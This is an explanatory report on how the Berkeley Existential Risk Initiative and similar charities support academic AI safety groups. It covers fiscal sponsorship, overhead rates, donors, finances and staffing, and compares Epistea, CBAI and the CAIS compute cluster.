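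MATS is an example of a project that moved out of such an arrangement. In 2023 its two directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were on BERI's payroll, much as they would be under Model A. In 2024 BERI granted $1,521,400 to MATS Research Inc., a separate charity, which could then employ its own staff. A university lab could do the same only by leaving the university.

Sponsors usually charge for this work. *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from the New York public-interest law group NYLPI, says the fee typically depends on the donations a project receives. For projects that join after June 2026, Educopia takes 15 percent of revenue under Model A and 10 percent under Model C. BERI does not appear to publish its rate. It reported $673,250 of income from "program services" in 2024, which may include sponsorship fees.

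A percentage fee rises with a project's funding even when the administrative work doesn't. At 10 percent, a project with one $2 million grant pays $200,000 and a project with one $200,000 grant pays $20,000, though each has only one grant agreement. Trust for Conservation Innovation's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2014) therefore treats a project's level of funding as one test of whether sponsorship makes financial sense.

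### Why the charity keeps control

BERI legally owns the balance it holds for a lab, though a professor may think of it as the lab's money. If a charity simply forwarded whatever it received, anyone could get a tax deduction for a private gift by routing it through the charity. Waldman and Adkins therefore stress that a sponsor keeps control of the funds and is not a "mere conduit".

The Bush Foundation, a Minnesota grantmaker, accepts a fiscal sponsorship agreement only if the sponsor has complete discretion over the money and no legal duty to spend it on the project (Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*). The agreement must also confirm that the project serves the sponsor's charitable purpose. The foundation makes the grant to the sponsor, which must meet its terms.

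The tax problem is milder with a university lab, because a university can receive deductible gifts itself. BERI must still control how its money is spent, and its directors must make sure that the money goes to its charitable mission and that restricted funds go where the donor intended. If a professor asks BERI to book a flight to a conference and add a week's holiday for the family, BERI has to refuse the holiday, even if the lab has plenty of money. In its 2024 filing, BERI says it takes on "ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator" for projects, which is much more than processing payments.

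Some sponsors watch a project closely and limit what it may buy, while others give it more freedom, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). BERI's appeal to academics suggests that it is one of the less restrictive sponsors. But if a lab and a charity disagree about a purchase from the lab's discretionary funds at the charity, the charity decides. The arrangement also means that the university doesn't see some of the lab's spending.

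### The overhead arithmetic

Besides being slow, a university takes overhead from research grants. It calculates overhead as a percentage of the direct costs, which are the costs of the project itself, and adds it on top. If the direct costs are D and the rate is r, the whole grant G has to cover both:

G = D + rD, so D = G / (1 + r)

At an overhead rate of 50 percent, a $100,000 grant leaves $66,667 for research, because the rate applies to the direct costs rather than the whole grant.

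Under an April 2024 agreement, Berkeley's overhead rate is 60.5 percent for research and 40 percent for other sponsored activities (Lawrence Hall of Science's *Contracts & Grants*). Each UC campus negotiates its rates with the federal government, but UC also applies them to projects with other sponsors, according to UCOP's *Background on Rate Agreements*. So the starting rate for research at Berkeley is 60.5 percent whether the sponsor is a private foundation or a federal agency.

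The table is calculated as if the university charges overhead on every direct cost. A charity instead takes its fee from the whole grant.

| Where the $100,000 goes | Charge | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, research rate | 60.5% of direct costs | $62,305 |
| Berkeley, other sponsored activities | 40% of direct costs | $71,429 |
| University, funder caps overhead at 10% | 10% of direct costs | $90,909 |
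| Charity with Educopia's Model A fee | 15% of the grant | $85,000 |
| Charity with Educopia's Model C fee | 10% of the grant | $90,000 |
| Charity that serves the lab for free | None | $100,000 |

A free service such as BERI's leaves the lab with $37,695 more than it would have under Berkeley's full research overhead rate. That is a lot of money for a small group, and would be a strong argument for outside accounts even if Berkeley's purchasing were fast.

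In practice the gap is often narrower, because universities charge overhead on only some costs, called modified total direct costs. The University of Denver's *Rate Summary* (2025) gives the usual definition, which includes salaries, benefits, supplies, services and travel but excludes tuition, scholarships, expensive equipment and most of any money the university passes to another institution.

If a lab spends $40,000 of its $100,000 grant on one large server, Berkeley's 60.5 percent overhead rate applies only to the other direct costs. The lab can spend $77,383 in all, including the server, and the university takes $22,617. If the lab spends the same $40,000 on ten laptops instead, it owes $24,200 in overhead on the laptops, because an item below $5,000 counts as a supply and bears indirect costs (UCLA, 2026). Some universities have since raised that limit to $10,000, so a $7,000 workstation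 that used to be exempt now incurs $4,235 in overhead at the same rate.

Under the usual definition, an AI safety lab pays overhead on computing it rents by the hour, because that counts as a service, but not on a large enough machine that it buys. The lab therefore saves the most by moving wages, travel, small purchases and rented computing to an outside charity, and saves little by moving the purchase of a big server.

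The 60.5 percent rate applies to sponsored research, not gifts. If a university charged a 5 percent fee on gifts, a $100,000 gift would leave the lab $95,000, compared with $90,000 through a charity that charged 10 percent. A donor willing to give without conditions may therefore have no reason to use a sponsor that charges a fee, except the hope that the money will be spent faster.

### When the funder already pays a low rate

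Many private funders refuse to pay full overhead. Among medical charities, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association pay 10 percent, and the Alliance for Lupus Research pays 8 percent, according to the *Indirect Cost Matrix* (2025), a list for university grant applicants. Government funders can also pay less than full overhead. The State of California's rate for on-campus projects at UC was 35 percent until June 2026, when it rose to 40 percent.

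Boston University charges full overhead unless the funder has a written policy limiting it, in which case the researcher only has to attach proof of the limit. Without such a policy, the provost must approve any reduction, and the proposal has to go in at least ten business days before the deadline. An AI safety donor who dislikes overhead could therefore do much to reduce it by publishing a cap, without involving a charity.

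If overhead is capped at 10 percent, the university leaves the lab $90,909 of a $100,000 grant. A charity with a 10 percent fee leaves $90,000, which is $909 less. A charity that takes a share f of the whole grant leaves the lab more than the university does only if the university's rate is above f / (1 − f). That threshold is 11.1 percent for a 10 percent fee and 17.6 percent for a 15 percent fee. A free service still leaves the lab with more money, but the cap reduces the gain from $37,695 to $9,091.

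The lab can also pay two sets of fees when a charity passes a grant on to a university. If the charity takes 10 percent of a $100,000 grant and the university then charges 60.5 percent overhead on the rest, only $56,075 is left for research, less than if the donor had given directly to the university. If the university's overhead were capped at 10 percent, $81,818 would reach the research. BERI made a $250,000 grant to Stanford University in 2024 and a $26,000 grant to Berkeley in 2023, but it isn't public whether BERI or the universities took anything from these grants.

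When a funder caps overhead, the university still has to pay the full cost of running its buildings. At Berkeley's full rate, direct costs of $90,909 would bring in $55,000 of overhead. Under a 10 percent cap, the university gets $9,091 and has to find the other $45,909 elsewhere. Boston University counts such a shortfall as its own contribution to the project, as does Washington University in *Federal Facilities & Administrative Rates Policies & Procedures*. In an older Boston University example, taking on $10,000 of a researcher's salary costs the university $12,760 with benefits and $20,888 once overhead is added at 63.7 percent.

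A shortfall in overhead can affect the researchers themselves. UC Merced's overhead rate for on-campus research was 55 percent, but many of its grants paid less. The campus shared overhead income internally only from grants that paid the full rate, until it proposed returning some of the income from all grants. Under the old rule, a professor's department received no overhead income from even a large grant if the donor capped overhead below the full rate.

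When the money goes to BERI, the university gets no overhead from it. If a BERI engineer works at a desk in the lab, the university still pays for the room, the electricity and the network. But its loss is smaller than $45,909 or $55,000, because overhead rates reflect average costs, and one more person in a half-empty office adds much less than the average. A remote assistant adds almost nothing. Universities themselves charge less overhead for off-campus research, and UC Merced's rate was only 26 percent. The objection that outside accounts use the university's buildings without paying for them is therefore strongest for a large group that does all its work on campus, and weak for an illustrator with a studio in another city.

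BERI also has overhead, which its donors pay for. In 2024 it reported $413,157 in management costs, or 5.5 percent of its spending. This figure can't be compared directly with 60.5 percent, because BERI works remotely, doesn't maintain laboratories, and may count some of the time its staff spend on a lab's purchases as program work rather than management. Still, it suggests that paying bills for other people's research costs far less than housing it.

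### The federal dispute over overhead

The federal government has tried to cut what it pays universities for overhead. In May 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted a standard rate of 15 percent for new grants to universities, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy were pursuing the same rate (Fresno State (2025)). At that rate, a $100,000 grant would leave $86,957 for research.

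Universities and their allies sued. Federal judges in Massachusetts ruled against all three agencies' caps during 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling against the NIH in January 2026. Universities have kept their negotiated rates. The University of Colorado agreed with the federal health department on 57.5 percent through the 2028 fiscal year, according to Harrop (2025), in *New Indirect Cost (Facilities and Administrative - F&A) Rates*. The University of Michigan also tells researchers to use its negotiated rates in new federal proposals, under an agreement with changes that took effect in July 2026, according to its *Facilities and Administrative Rates for Federal Sponsored Programs*. The 15 percent cap has not become the normal rate, though Congress or the administration could still change the rules.

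Even a successful cap might save researchers less than the lower rate suggests. Fresno State advised its staff to respond to lower rates by charging more costs, such as office space, directly to the project. It gave a campus-wide average cost of $33.67 per square foot for office space, so a 200-square-foot office would add $6,734 to the project's direct costs and reduce the $86,957 to about $80,200.

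The dispute affects AI safety groups with private donors only indirectly, because a cap on federal grants doesn't limit what Berkeley charges a foundation. If UC's negotiated rates fell to 15 percent and UC kept applying them to everyone, the gain from a free outside account would drop from $37,695 to $13,043 per $100,000, and a charity with a 15 percent fee would leave less to spend than the university would. But a university that loses federal income could push private funders to pay more, which would make outside accounts more attractive. Neither outcome would change how long it takes to approve a new supplier, so a professor who went to BERI to avoid that wait would still have reason to stay.

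## Who pays for the support and which groups receive it

BERI can provide free help only if others pay its staff, so it needs both general support and money earmarked for a single group or project. It can spend general support on anything in its mission, including its own salaries, audit and insurance.

Some grants fund a whole program rather than a specific group. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 for its university program, so BERI could choose which groups to help with the money but couldn't spend it on unrelated work.

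### Who pays the staff

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which took over much of BERI's former role in Jaan Tallinn's giving, now recommends grants to BERI. It lists general support for BERI separately from money for particular projects. The totals below exclude extra amounts of $239,000 in 2025 and $786,000 in 2026, which the fund lists separately.

| Funding round | General support for BERI | Earmarked for projects through BERI |
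|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $126,000 | $285,000 |
| 2025 | None | $990,000 |
| 2026 | $549,000 | $2,466,000 |

Each earmarked grant brings BERI more work, because someone has to negotiate the agreement, set up a budget, pay the bills and report to the donor. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. At Elizabeth Cooper's 2024 base salary, about $61 an hour, three hours of work a month on the group would cost about $6,600 over three years, or 22 percent of the grant. If the whole $30,000 goes to the lab's own expenses, BERI has to pay the $6,600 from other funds.

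In 2024 BERI paid Cooper and Sawyer Bernath, its two leaders that year, about $290,000 including benefits, according to the tax filing on Siviq. The fund's general support for that year would have covered less than half of that amount. In 2025 the fund recommended no general support, while the money it earmarked for projects through BERI more than tripled. BERI therefore needed other donors, reserves or fees to keep its service free.

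### The donors up to 2022

The EA Forum entry on BERI gives the following totals as of July 2022, covering both general support and collaborations:

| Donor | Total by July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Over $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Over $3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $1.6 million |
| Future Fund | $100,000 |
| All others | About $5 million |

A user called "sawyer", presumably Bernath, entered these figures on 20 July 2022, according to the EA Forum's edit history. The figures are plausible, since they total at least $17 million and BERI's tax filings show income of $15.6 million by the end of 2021 and another $6.9 million during 2022.

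BERI's funding was less varied than it looks from the list. Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which names him as the source of every grant it recommended to BERI from late 2023 to 2025. If he also paid for most of the fund's earlier grants to BERI, he provided about half of the $17 million. But university labs received much less than that from him, because about $5 million of his money was for grants BERI made to other organizations.

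### The donors since 2022

Public records identify more recent donors less clearly. Grantable, a company that compiles grants from US tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024 on its page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It lists about two-thirds of this, $12.9 million, as coming through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $3.2 million from Founders Pledge and $2.0 million from the National Philanthropic Trust.

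These three organizations mostly pass on other people's money. With a donor-advised fund, for example, a donor gives money to a foundation, takes the tax deduction and later recommends which charities should get the money. The foundation then makes the grant in its own name. The $12.9 million could therefore have come from one person or from dozens. BERI names donors on its website only if they agree.

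Some of the money from Founders Pledge may well be Tallinn's, because it described a 2023 grant as "general support of BERI-CLTC and BERI-CHAI collaborations", which resembles the Survival and Flourishing Fund's wording for its recommendations. CLTC is the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. In 2021 Founders Pledge gave $1,596,000 for work that included research centers at Oxford and Cambridge, a Stanford initiative, the CHAI collaboration and a program for machine learning engineers.

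Other donors are easier to identify. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave $365,000 for BERI's work with CHAI, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $237,000 for MATS. Moskovitz is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he joined Tallinn as a donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, and he accounts for $2.1 million of the $3.0 million in the table above. So Tallinn and Moskovitz, who provided most of BERI's funding in its early years, are still among its most important donors.

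BERI has become less dependent on the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation's grants equaled 76 percent of BERI's contributions in 2022, 70 percent in 2023 and 31 percent in 2024. These shares are approximate because grantmakers don't all use the same financial year. The foundation is also an intermediary, and donors can move their accounts to other foundations, so the decline may not mean that BERI relies less on the same donors.

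To qualify as a public charity for tax purposes, a group like BERI normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. BERI reported 86.8 percent in its 2023 filing, according to Siviq. But grants from other public charities, including those from donor-advised funds, generally count in full as public support, so a charity can pass the test easily even if a few rich people provide most of its money.

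### Income and spending

BERI's yearly income has varied much more than its spending. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from Siviq.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.28 | 0.67 | 7.61 |
| 2018 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 5.44 |
| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 | 6.12 |
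| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 | 4.31 |

Most of BERI's income in 2017 was money Tallinn gave it to make grants, and BERI spent more than it took in for the next three years as it paid that money out. The second rise had more to do with BERI's own programs. Spending doubled in 2023, when MATS accounted for more than half of the total.

BERI's $1.8 million deficit in 2024 was less serious than its size suggests, because BERI was mostly spending money that donors had already given for particular projects. Those restricted funds fell by $2.0 million, while the money BERI could use for any purpose rose by $194,000. The grant to the new MATS charity accounted for $1.5 million of BERI's spending.

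BERI's university support grew as MATS was leaving. Spending on its main collaborations program rose 65 percent, from $2.3 million in 2023 to $3.7 million in 2024. BERI named the same seven universities in both years' filings: Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. Most of the growth probably came from more groups or larger projects at universities where BERI already worked.

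### How groups get in

Groups can apply for BERI's help when it opens an application round, as it did in 2020, in 2022, and in 2023, when it called for "trial collaborators" (EA Forum). Selected applicants become eligible for BERI's services. BERI describes the trial collaborations as smaller and more exploratory than its main program and open to a wider variety of academic groups.

A trial limits BERI's risk in the same way as the two-month trials it once planned for new contractors. BERI can find out whether a professor sends requests, and whether BERI can handle them, before it commits more staff time. The professor also learns whether the service is worth the trouble of dealing with another organization. BERI's filings don't include the number of trial groups or how many joined the main program.

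BERI's description of its university program implies that, to qualify, a group must be working to reduce existential risk and must need something its university doesn't readily provide. Both conditions leave a lot to BERI's judgment. For example, a lab that makes image classifiers more reliable could present its work as AI safety or as ordinary engineering. BERI's advertisement for a deputy director lists evaluating "promising new projects and partnerships" among the job's duties.

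Open Philanthropy gave its $70,000 grant to enlarge the 2024 cohort of selected applicants. The timing suggests that these were the trial collaborators. If so, the grant equaled 36 percent of what BERI spent on trials in 2024. But spending on trials fell that year, from $220,664 to $196,602, and the filings can't show whether the cohort grew. BERI may have accepted more groups that each cost less, moved some groups into the main program, or kept part of the grant for later.

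A group can also come to BERI with a donor. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends money for a project and names BERI as the receiving charity, it has already judged the project worth supporting. BERI still has to agree to take the money, but it doesn't have to raise the project's budget from its own donors. A new group without a donor needs BERI's time and may also need its money.

### Who doesn't get help

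Most academics are ineligible because of their subject, however slow their universities are. BERI may still turn down applicants in the right field if it lacks the staff time or general support to take them on. It may also favor famous universities, since six of the seven in its main program are among the best known in the world. Researchers at a small college may have less administrative help, but they are also less likely to know BERI's staff or donors.

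A researcher who leaves a supported group can lose the support. Suppose a postdoc in the Algorithmic Alignment Group uses money that BERI holds for the group to pay a programmer, then takes a job at another university. The donor gave the money for the group, so the postdoc can't take a share of it. The programmer can follow only if someone finds new funding. If the professor moves instead, BERI may be able to continue its support, depending on the donor's terms and on whether the group moves too.

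The postdoc could apply for a separate collaboration or an individual grant. BERI supports individuals as well as groups, and in 2024 it gave $193,600 to individuals in the United States. Separate money can also go to people who have finished a program. For example, the fiscal sponsor Ashgro gave BERI $10,320 for "post-MATS scholars" in 2024, according to Grantable.

### More sponsored projects

BERI can use fiscal sponsorship to help projects that don't belong to a university lab. In the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named BERI as the receiving charity for the Oxford China Policy Lab, the ILINA Program, GreenEarth and the Conflict Superintelligence Institute. It also named BERI for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and the collaboration with CLTC. The Oxford China Policy Lab accounts for $1,395,000, more than half of the earmarked total.

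The fund's list doesn't show which of these projects BERI formally sponsors. A sponsored project depends on BERI for much more than a university lab does, including its bank account and contracts.

Sponsorship may also help BERI pay for its free services. BERI reported no income from "program services" in 2022, $279,826 in 2023 and $673,250 in 2024. If these were sponsorship fees, the 2024 amount would have covered BERI's $413,157 in management costs, and sponsored projects would have been helping to pay for university labs. But the income may have been something other than fees, because BERI seems to have counted the $279,826 among gifts and grants in another part of its 2023 filing.

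### The 2026 figures

Cooper wrote in a 2026 EA Forum comment that BERI supported over 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and had exceeded $8.26 million "in grants" in 2025. She also announced *Coming Up for Air*, BERI's first blog post in nearly two years, about the charity's past and plans.

"In grants" more likely means money BERI received than money it paid out. On its home page, BERI reports over $33 million in program spending since 2017. Program spending had reached at most $30.1 million by the end of 2024, which is BERI's total spending minus its management and fundraising costs for 2023 and 2024. If BERI had paid out another $8.26 million in 2025, the total would probably be well above $35 million.

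Without MATS, BERI's programs cost $3.9 million in 2024. Adding a similar amount for 2025 gives at most about $34 million, which is much closer to the $33 million on BERI's home page. BERI paid out $2.5 million in grants in 2024, so $8.26 million would mean that its grants more than tripled in one year. This argument would fail if BERI hadn't updated the $33 million figure for some time. The 2025 tax filing should resolve the question.

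If BERI received the $8.26 million, its 2025 income was its highest since 2017, when it took in almost the same amount. The sum could include multi-year grants, part of which BERI would spend in later years.

The number of collaborations is less clear. BERI's home page has a headline figure of "150+" groups and projects supported, but elsewhere on the page BERI gives the number as "over 115", and in another version of the same paragraph as "over 105". All three look like running totals that BERI may have updated at different times, whereas Cooper's figure is for active collaborations.

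The figure of 115 "active" groups seems more likely to be an earlier running total, loosely described, than the number BERI helps now. If BERI helps 115 groups now and has helped 150 in total, more than three-quarters of all the groups from nine years are still active, even though BERI has ended several programs. The number of groups that use BERI in a typical month could be much smaller.

### The return of the FTX money

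The Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given BERI $100,000 by July 2022. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its new managers asked charities to return FTX's donations to help repay customers and other creditors. A bankruptcy court can sometimes order a charity to return a gift even if the charity did nothing wrong. In 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds (EA Forum).

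The $389,745 that BERI recorded as returned grant funds in 2023 may be this repayment. BERI's debts rose by about $650,000 in 2023 and fell by almost as much in 2024, which is consistent with recording the repayment in 2023 and paying it in 2024. But $389,745 is nearly four times the $100,000 that BERI is known to have received from the Future Fund. BERI may have received more FTX money later in 2022, or it may have returned another donor's grant as well.

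A repayment like this affects general support most, because BERI has to use unrestricted money to repay a donation it has already spent on a lab's engineer. BERI had $697,155 in unrestricted money at the end of 2023, so losing another $390,000 would have taken more than half of it.

At the end of 2024, BERI's unrestricted balance was $891,498, enough to cover about two years of management and fundraising costs. If that balance includes BERI's $385,903 of equipment, which can't be used to pay salaries, the rest would cover little more than a year. BERI could therefore survive one bad funding round, but probably not a long period without its main donors unless it cut services or charged for them.

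### The search for a successor

BERI also depends on very few people. It reported 36 employees for 2024, but most worked on particular projects. Cooper described the deputy director's job in 2026 as covering what would be "five or six roles at a larger organization", including accounting, grants, legal work, personnel and direct help for collaborations.

She called the job an "explicit succession position". BERI offered a salary of $110,000 to $150,000 a year and a $3,000 bonus to anyone who referred the successful candidate. It expected to make several more hires within 12 months. Having so few staff may already have slowed BERI's public reporting. When BERI updated its donor list in July 2025, the newest annual report on its website was for 2023.

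BERI has managed a succession like this before, when Cooper, then the deputy, replaced Bernath. Bernath stayed on the board, so BERI kept some of his knowledge of old agreements and donors.

The next handover could be harder because BERI now has more sponsored projects, whose staff may depend on it for their pay. BERI was looking for a deputy in October 2024 and again in 2026, though it isn't clear whether it filled the job in between. If the search takes nine months, like the one that found Cooper, and the deputy then needs one to two years to learn the work, BERI won't have a successor ready before 2028.

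## Other forms of outside support for academic safety groups

BERI's small core staff supports groups at seven or more universities. Other charities have narrower roles. The Forethought Foundation worked closely with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how people can do the most good. In Prague, Epistea supports the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University and a few other projects. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) helps students at Harvard and MIT. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US research nonprofit, has given academics free use of a large computing cluster.

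| | What it supplies | Who employs the staff | Who controls the money | What the university contributes | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | Staff, purchases, flexible funds | BERI, for the people it adds to a lab | BERI | The lab, its professor and its space | Running |
| Forethought and GPI | Research, promotion of the field | Oxford, apparently, for most of GPI | Effective Ventures Foundation and Oxford, for GPI's main grants | The institute itself | Both closed |
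| Epistea and ACS | Accounts, travel, visa help, events | Epistea, for its own team; unclear for ACS researchers | Epistea, for the grants it receives | An academic home | Probably running |
| CBAI | Stipends, housing, office, computing | CBAI | CBAI | Students and some mentors | Running, expanding |
| CAIS cluster | Computing and technical help | CAIS, for the cluster team | CAIS | Professors, students and their salaries | Open to existing users, probably closed to most new ones |

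### One charity and one institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 with philosophers, economists and psychologists. According to its own history, it held 20 academic workshops over seven years and ran a summer fellowship and a program for economists preparing for a doctorate. Some of its philosophers wrote about AI, including how to design agents that don't resist being shut down, but much of its research was on ethics and the economics of the long-term future rather than technical AI safety.

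The philosopher William MacAskill founded Forethought in the same year as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. GPI's publication list marks him as GPI staff, so he linked the charity and the institute much as Critch linked BERI and CHAI. A charity this close to its partner can hear about a problem before anyone files a request, and it has to learn only one university's rules.

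Forethought had three research areas of its own by 2022 and doesn't seem to have been a payroll and purchasing office like BERI. Open Philanthropy gave it £278,488 to promote academic research on global priorities. Open Philanthropy funded GPI's operations separately, granting £2,065,000, apparently in February 2023, through the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two later grants totaling £2,395,000 went through the same charity and Oxford University (Open Philanthropy).

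GPI may have used both channels so that it could pay salaries through Oxford and keep some flexible money outside, but the split isn't public. It is also unclear whether Forethought helped GPI hire. GPI kept recruiting after the Future of Humanity Institute, in the same faculty and offices, no longer could, and some people in the effective altruism movement credited Forethought. Others believed that most or all of GPI's staff were ordinary university employees. If they were right, Forethought probably explains little of the difference in hiring.

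A charity with one partner has nobody left to serve if the partner closes. At Oxford the charity closed first, in 2024, and GPI followed at the end of July 2025. Neither gave a public reason that would connect the two closures. GPI had received millions of pounds for running costs only a few years earlier, some of it through an outside charity, and this was not enough to keep it open. (Forethought Research, which MacAskill also co-founded, is a different organization.)

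### A service office in Prague

Epistea's work overlaps much more with BERI's. Jan Kulveit, who studies complex systems and AI alignment, founded it with a small group in 2019 to run rationality workshops. The pandemic stopped the workshops, and most of the original staff left. In 2022, Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor for her own projects, and she and Kulveit rebuilt Epistea as an umbrella organization under her leadership.

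Epistea's *Announcing a new organization* lists services including fiscal sponsorship, accounting, travel bookings, reimbursements, visas and conference organization. Epistea presents itself as a good fit for projects in the European Union. For a group in Prague, a local office has advantages over an American charity, which might have to treat a Czech assistant as a freelancer or pay an employer-of-record firm. The visa service may only help researchers with their applications, which is much less work than sponsoring them as their employer.

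Kulveit coordinates a research area at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study that examines how people and AI systems interact. The center's web page, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists four other contributors. This arrangement gives the researchers an academic affiliation and colleagues in other fields, but it is unclear whether the university, Epistea or both pay their wages.

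Epistea receives at least some of the donations intended for ACS. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $58,000 for ACS, with Epistea as the receiving charity, according to *General Support of ACS*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grants database. In 2025 the fund recommended $706,000, again through Epistea, including $306,000 in matching-pledge funding (Longterm Wiki). Matching pledges usually pay out only if other donors also give, so ACS may have received less than the full amount.

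Epistea charges for its work, so larger grants for ACS can also help pay for the office. A 10 percent fee, for example, would bring in $5,800 from the 2023 grant and $70,600 from the 2025 grant. When Epistea announced its new form, it had no institutional funding and relied on project money and overhead fees, which it called "not ideal".

Epistea's staff also did substantial work outside ACS. Kotíková led four full-time employees and four contractors, and the team ran a coworking house, a residency program and a season of events in Prague. It also supported a summer school and another research organization. Epistea's link to ACS therefore rests more on Kulveit's role in both organizations than on any commitment to serve ACS alone. The Center for Theoretical Study still listed Kulveit among its people in April 2026. That listing and the 2025 grant make it likely that the arrangement continues,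 but neither partner seems to have confirmed it since.

### A regional charity for students

Students who want to do AI safety research usually have no grant, budget code or authority to hire anyone. BERI's services help existing labs, so they reach these students only through a professor. Four organizers founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to get more people working on AI risk by supporting research and outreach around Boston. It supports two student groups, the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative).

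CBAI also runs a ten-week research fellowship. Each fellow gets an $8,000 stipend, housing, weekday lunches and dinners, up to $10,000 of computing, and a desk in a Harvard Square office that is open day and night (Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative). The two student groups share the workspace, so new fellows meet people who already know the local labs.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) designs its research fellowship, pays the stipends and rents the space. Harvard and MIT contribute students and some of the researchers who meet fellows each week. Other researchers come from companies such as Google DeepMind, according to CBAI's *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)*. A professor may gain a capable junior colleague for ten weeks, but would still have to look elsewhere for help paying a supplier or hiring a programmer quickly.

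Much of CBAI's known funding has come from Open Philanthropy, which lists four grants to it totaling $2,185,741. More than half of this, $1,170,000, was for the operating costs of the two student groups (Open Philanthropy). Holding the money at CBAI spares the students a lot of university administration, but if Open Philanthropy stopped funding CBAI, groups at two universities could lose their support at the same time. CBAI also takes public donations, and Open Philanthropy's share of its income isn't known.

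In 2026, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) had money to expand. It planned several fellowship rounds and was doubling its team, according to *Fellowship Operations Associate*, its advertisement for someone to handle events, suppliers and daily logistics. The job paid $70,000 to $90,000 a year (Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative).

### A shared computing cluster

Experiments on large AI models need many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) (2023) reports that it launched a cluster for AI safety researchers in February 2023. The cluster originally had 256 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs in 32 machines. CAIS ran it on Oracle's cloud service, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. CAIS staff helped researchers use the cluster.

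By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024, it had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). Other papers had cited them more than 4,000 times. The Center for AI Safety has named 16 professors among the users, from 14 universities including ETH Zurich, the University of Tübingen and a leading South Korean technical university. That is twice as many universities as BERI named in its main program, though giving researchers access to a cluster is a much smaller commitment than employing staff for them.

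These numbers are a better measure of how much the cluster was used than of how much it helped. The papers include work by CAIS's own director, Dan Hendrycks, so they don't all represent help to outside academics. Some projects also probably needed the cluster much less than others. In one supported study, researchers showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to strip most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model. A university lab could have afforded that demonstration, though finding the method may have taken many more runs.

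In a 2023 CAIS survey of labs using its cluster, 70 percent of respondents said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it sped up their work significantly. CAIS did not report how many labs answered, and labs that want to keep free computing have an incentive to rate it favorably. Still, the answers are plausible for large experiments, since few professors can afford to rent dozens of comparable chips for a month on an ordinary grant.

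Using the cluster also avoids university overhead. At Berkeley's full research rate, $10,000 of rented computing uses up $16,050 of a grant, while time on the CAIS machines costs the grant nothing. The university still employs and pays the researchers, so the cluster does not reduce hiring delays caused by a slow personnel office.

CAIS gives researchers free computing but controls how they use it. Its staff approve each project, and the lead researcher can initially add four collaborators. Access lasts until one of three reviews held each year, in roughly February, June and October, when the team must report on its research (Center for AI Safety). CAIS doesn't cap the total computing a full project may use, but a single job needs special permission to run for more than 48 hours. CAIS prohibits work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, and researchers found doing it can lose access.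 Researchers whose results raise a new question must apply again to pursue it, while a lab with discretionary funds at BERI can often do so without reapplying.

Researchers also tend to need the chips in the same weeks, because they submit to the same few AI conferences. CAIS warns that reserving chips before conference deadlines may be impossible. If all 63 projects from 2023 had run at once, each would have had about four of the 256 chips. The scheduling software also gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips, so the largest experiments, which labs can least afford to run elsewhere, may wait longest.

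New researchers have found it increasingly hard to get computing through CAIS. Because its capacity was limited, CAIS first gave priority to professors. It later accepted new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. By February 2025, Schmidt Sciences had funded 27 projects and arranged computing for them through CAIS (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025).

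The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* is closed to new applicants, but the center's *Work overview*, which features a paper from April 2026, still describes free access for researchers. Most likely, existing projects continue while most newcomers can't join. In another call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences offered either money for computing or access to its own machines, so its grantees may no longer need the CAIS cluster.

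### Combining them

A lab can use more than one of these. Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, for which BERI received a grant, has also co-written papers that used the CAIS cluster. A lab can have BERI pay for a programmer or a flight and run its large experiments on the CAIS cluster. BERI could in principle buy the computing too, but a shared cluster lets one lab use chips that another has left idle. That is far cheaper than owning a cluster when a lab needs heavy computing for only a few weeks.

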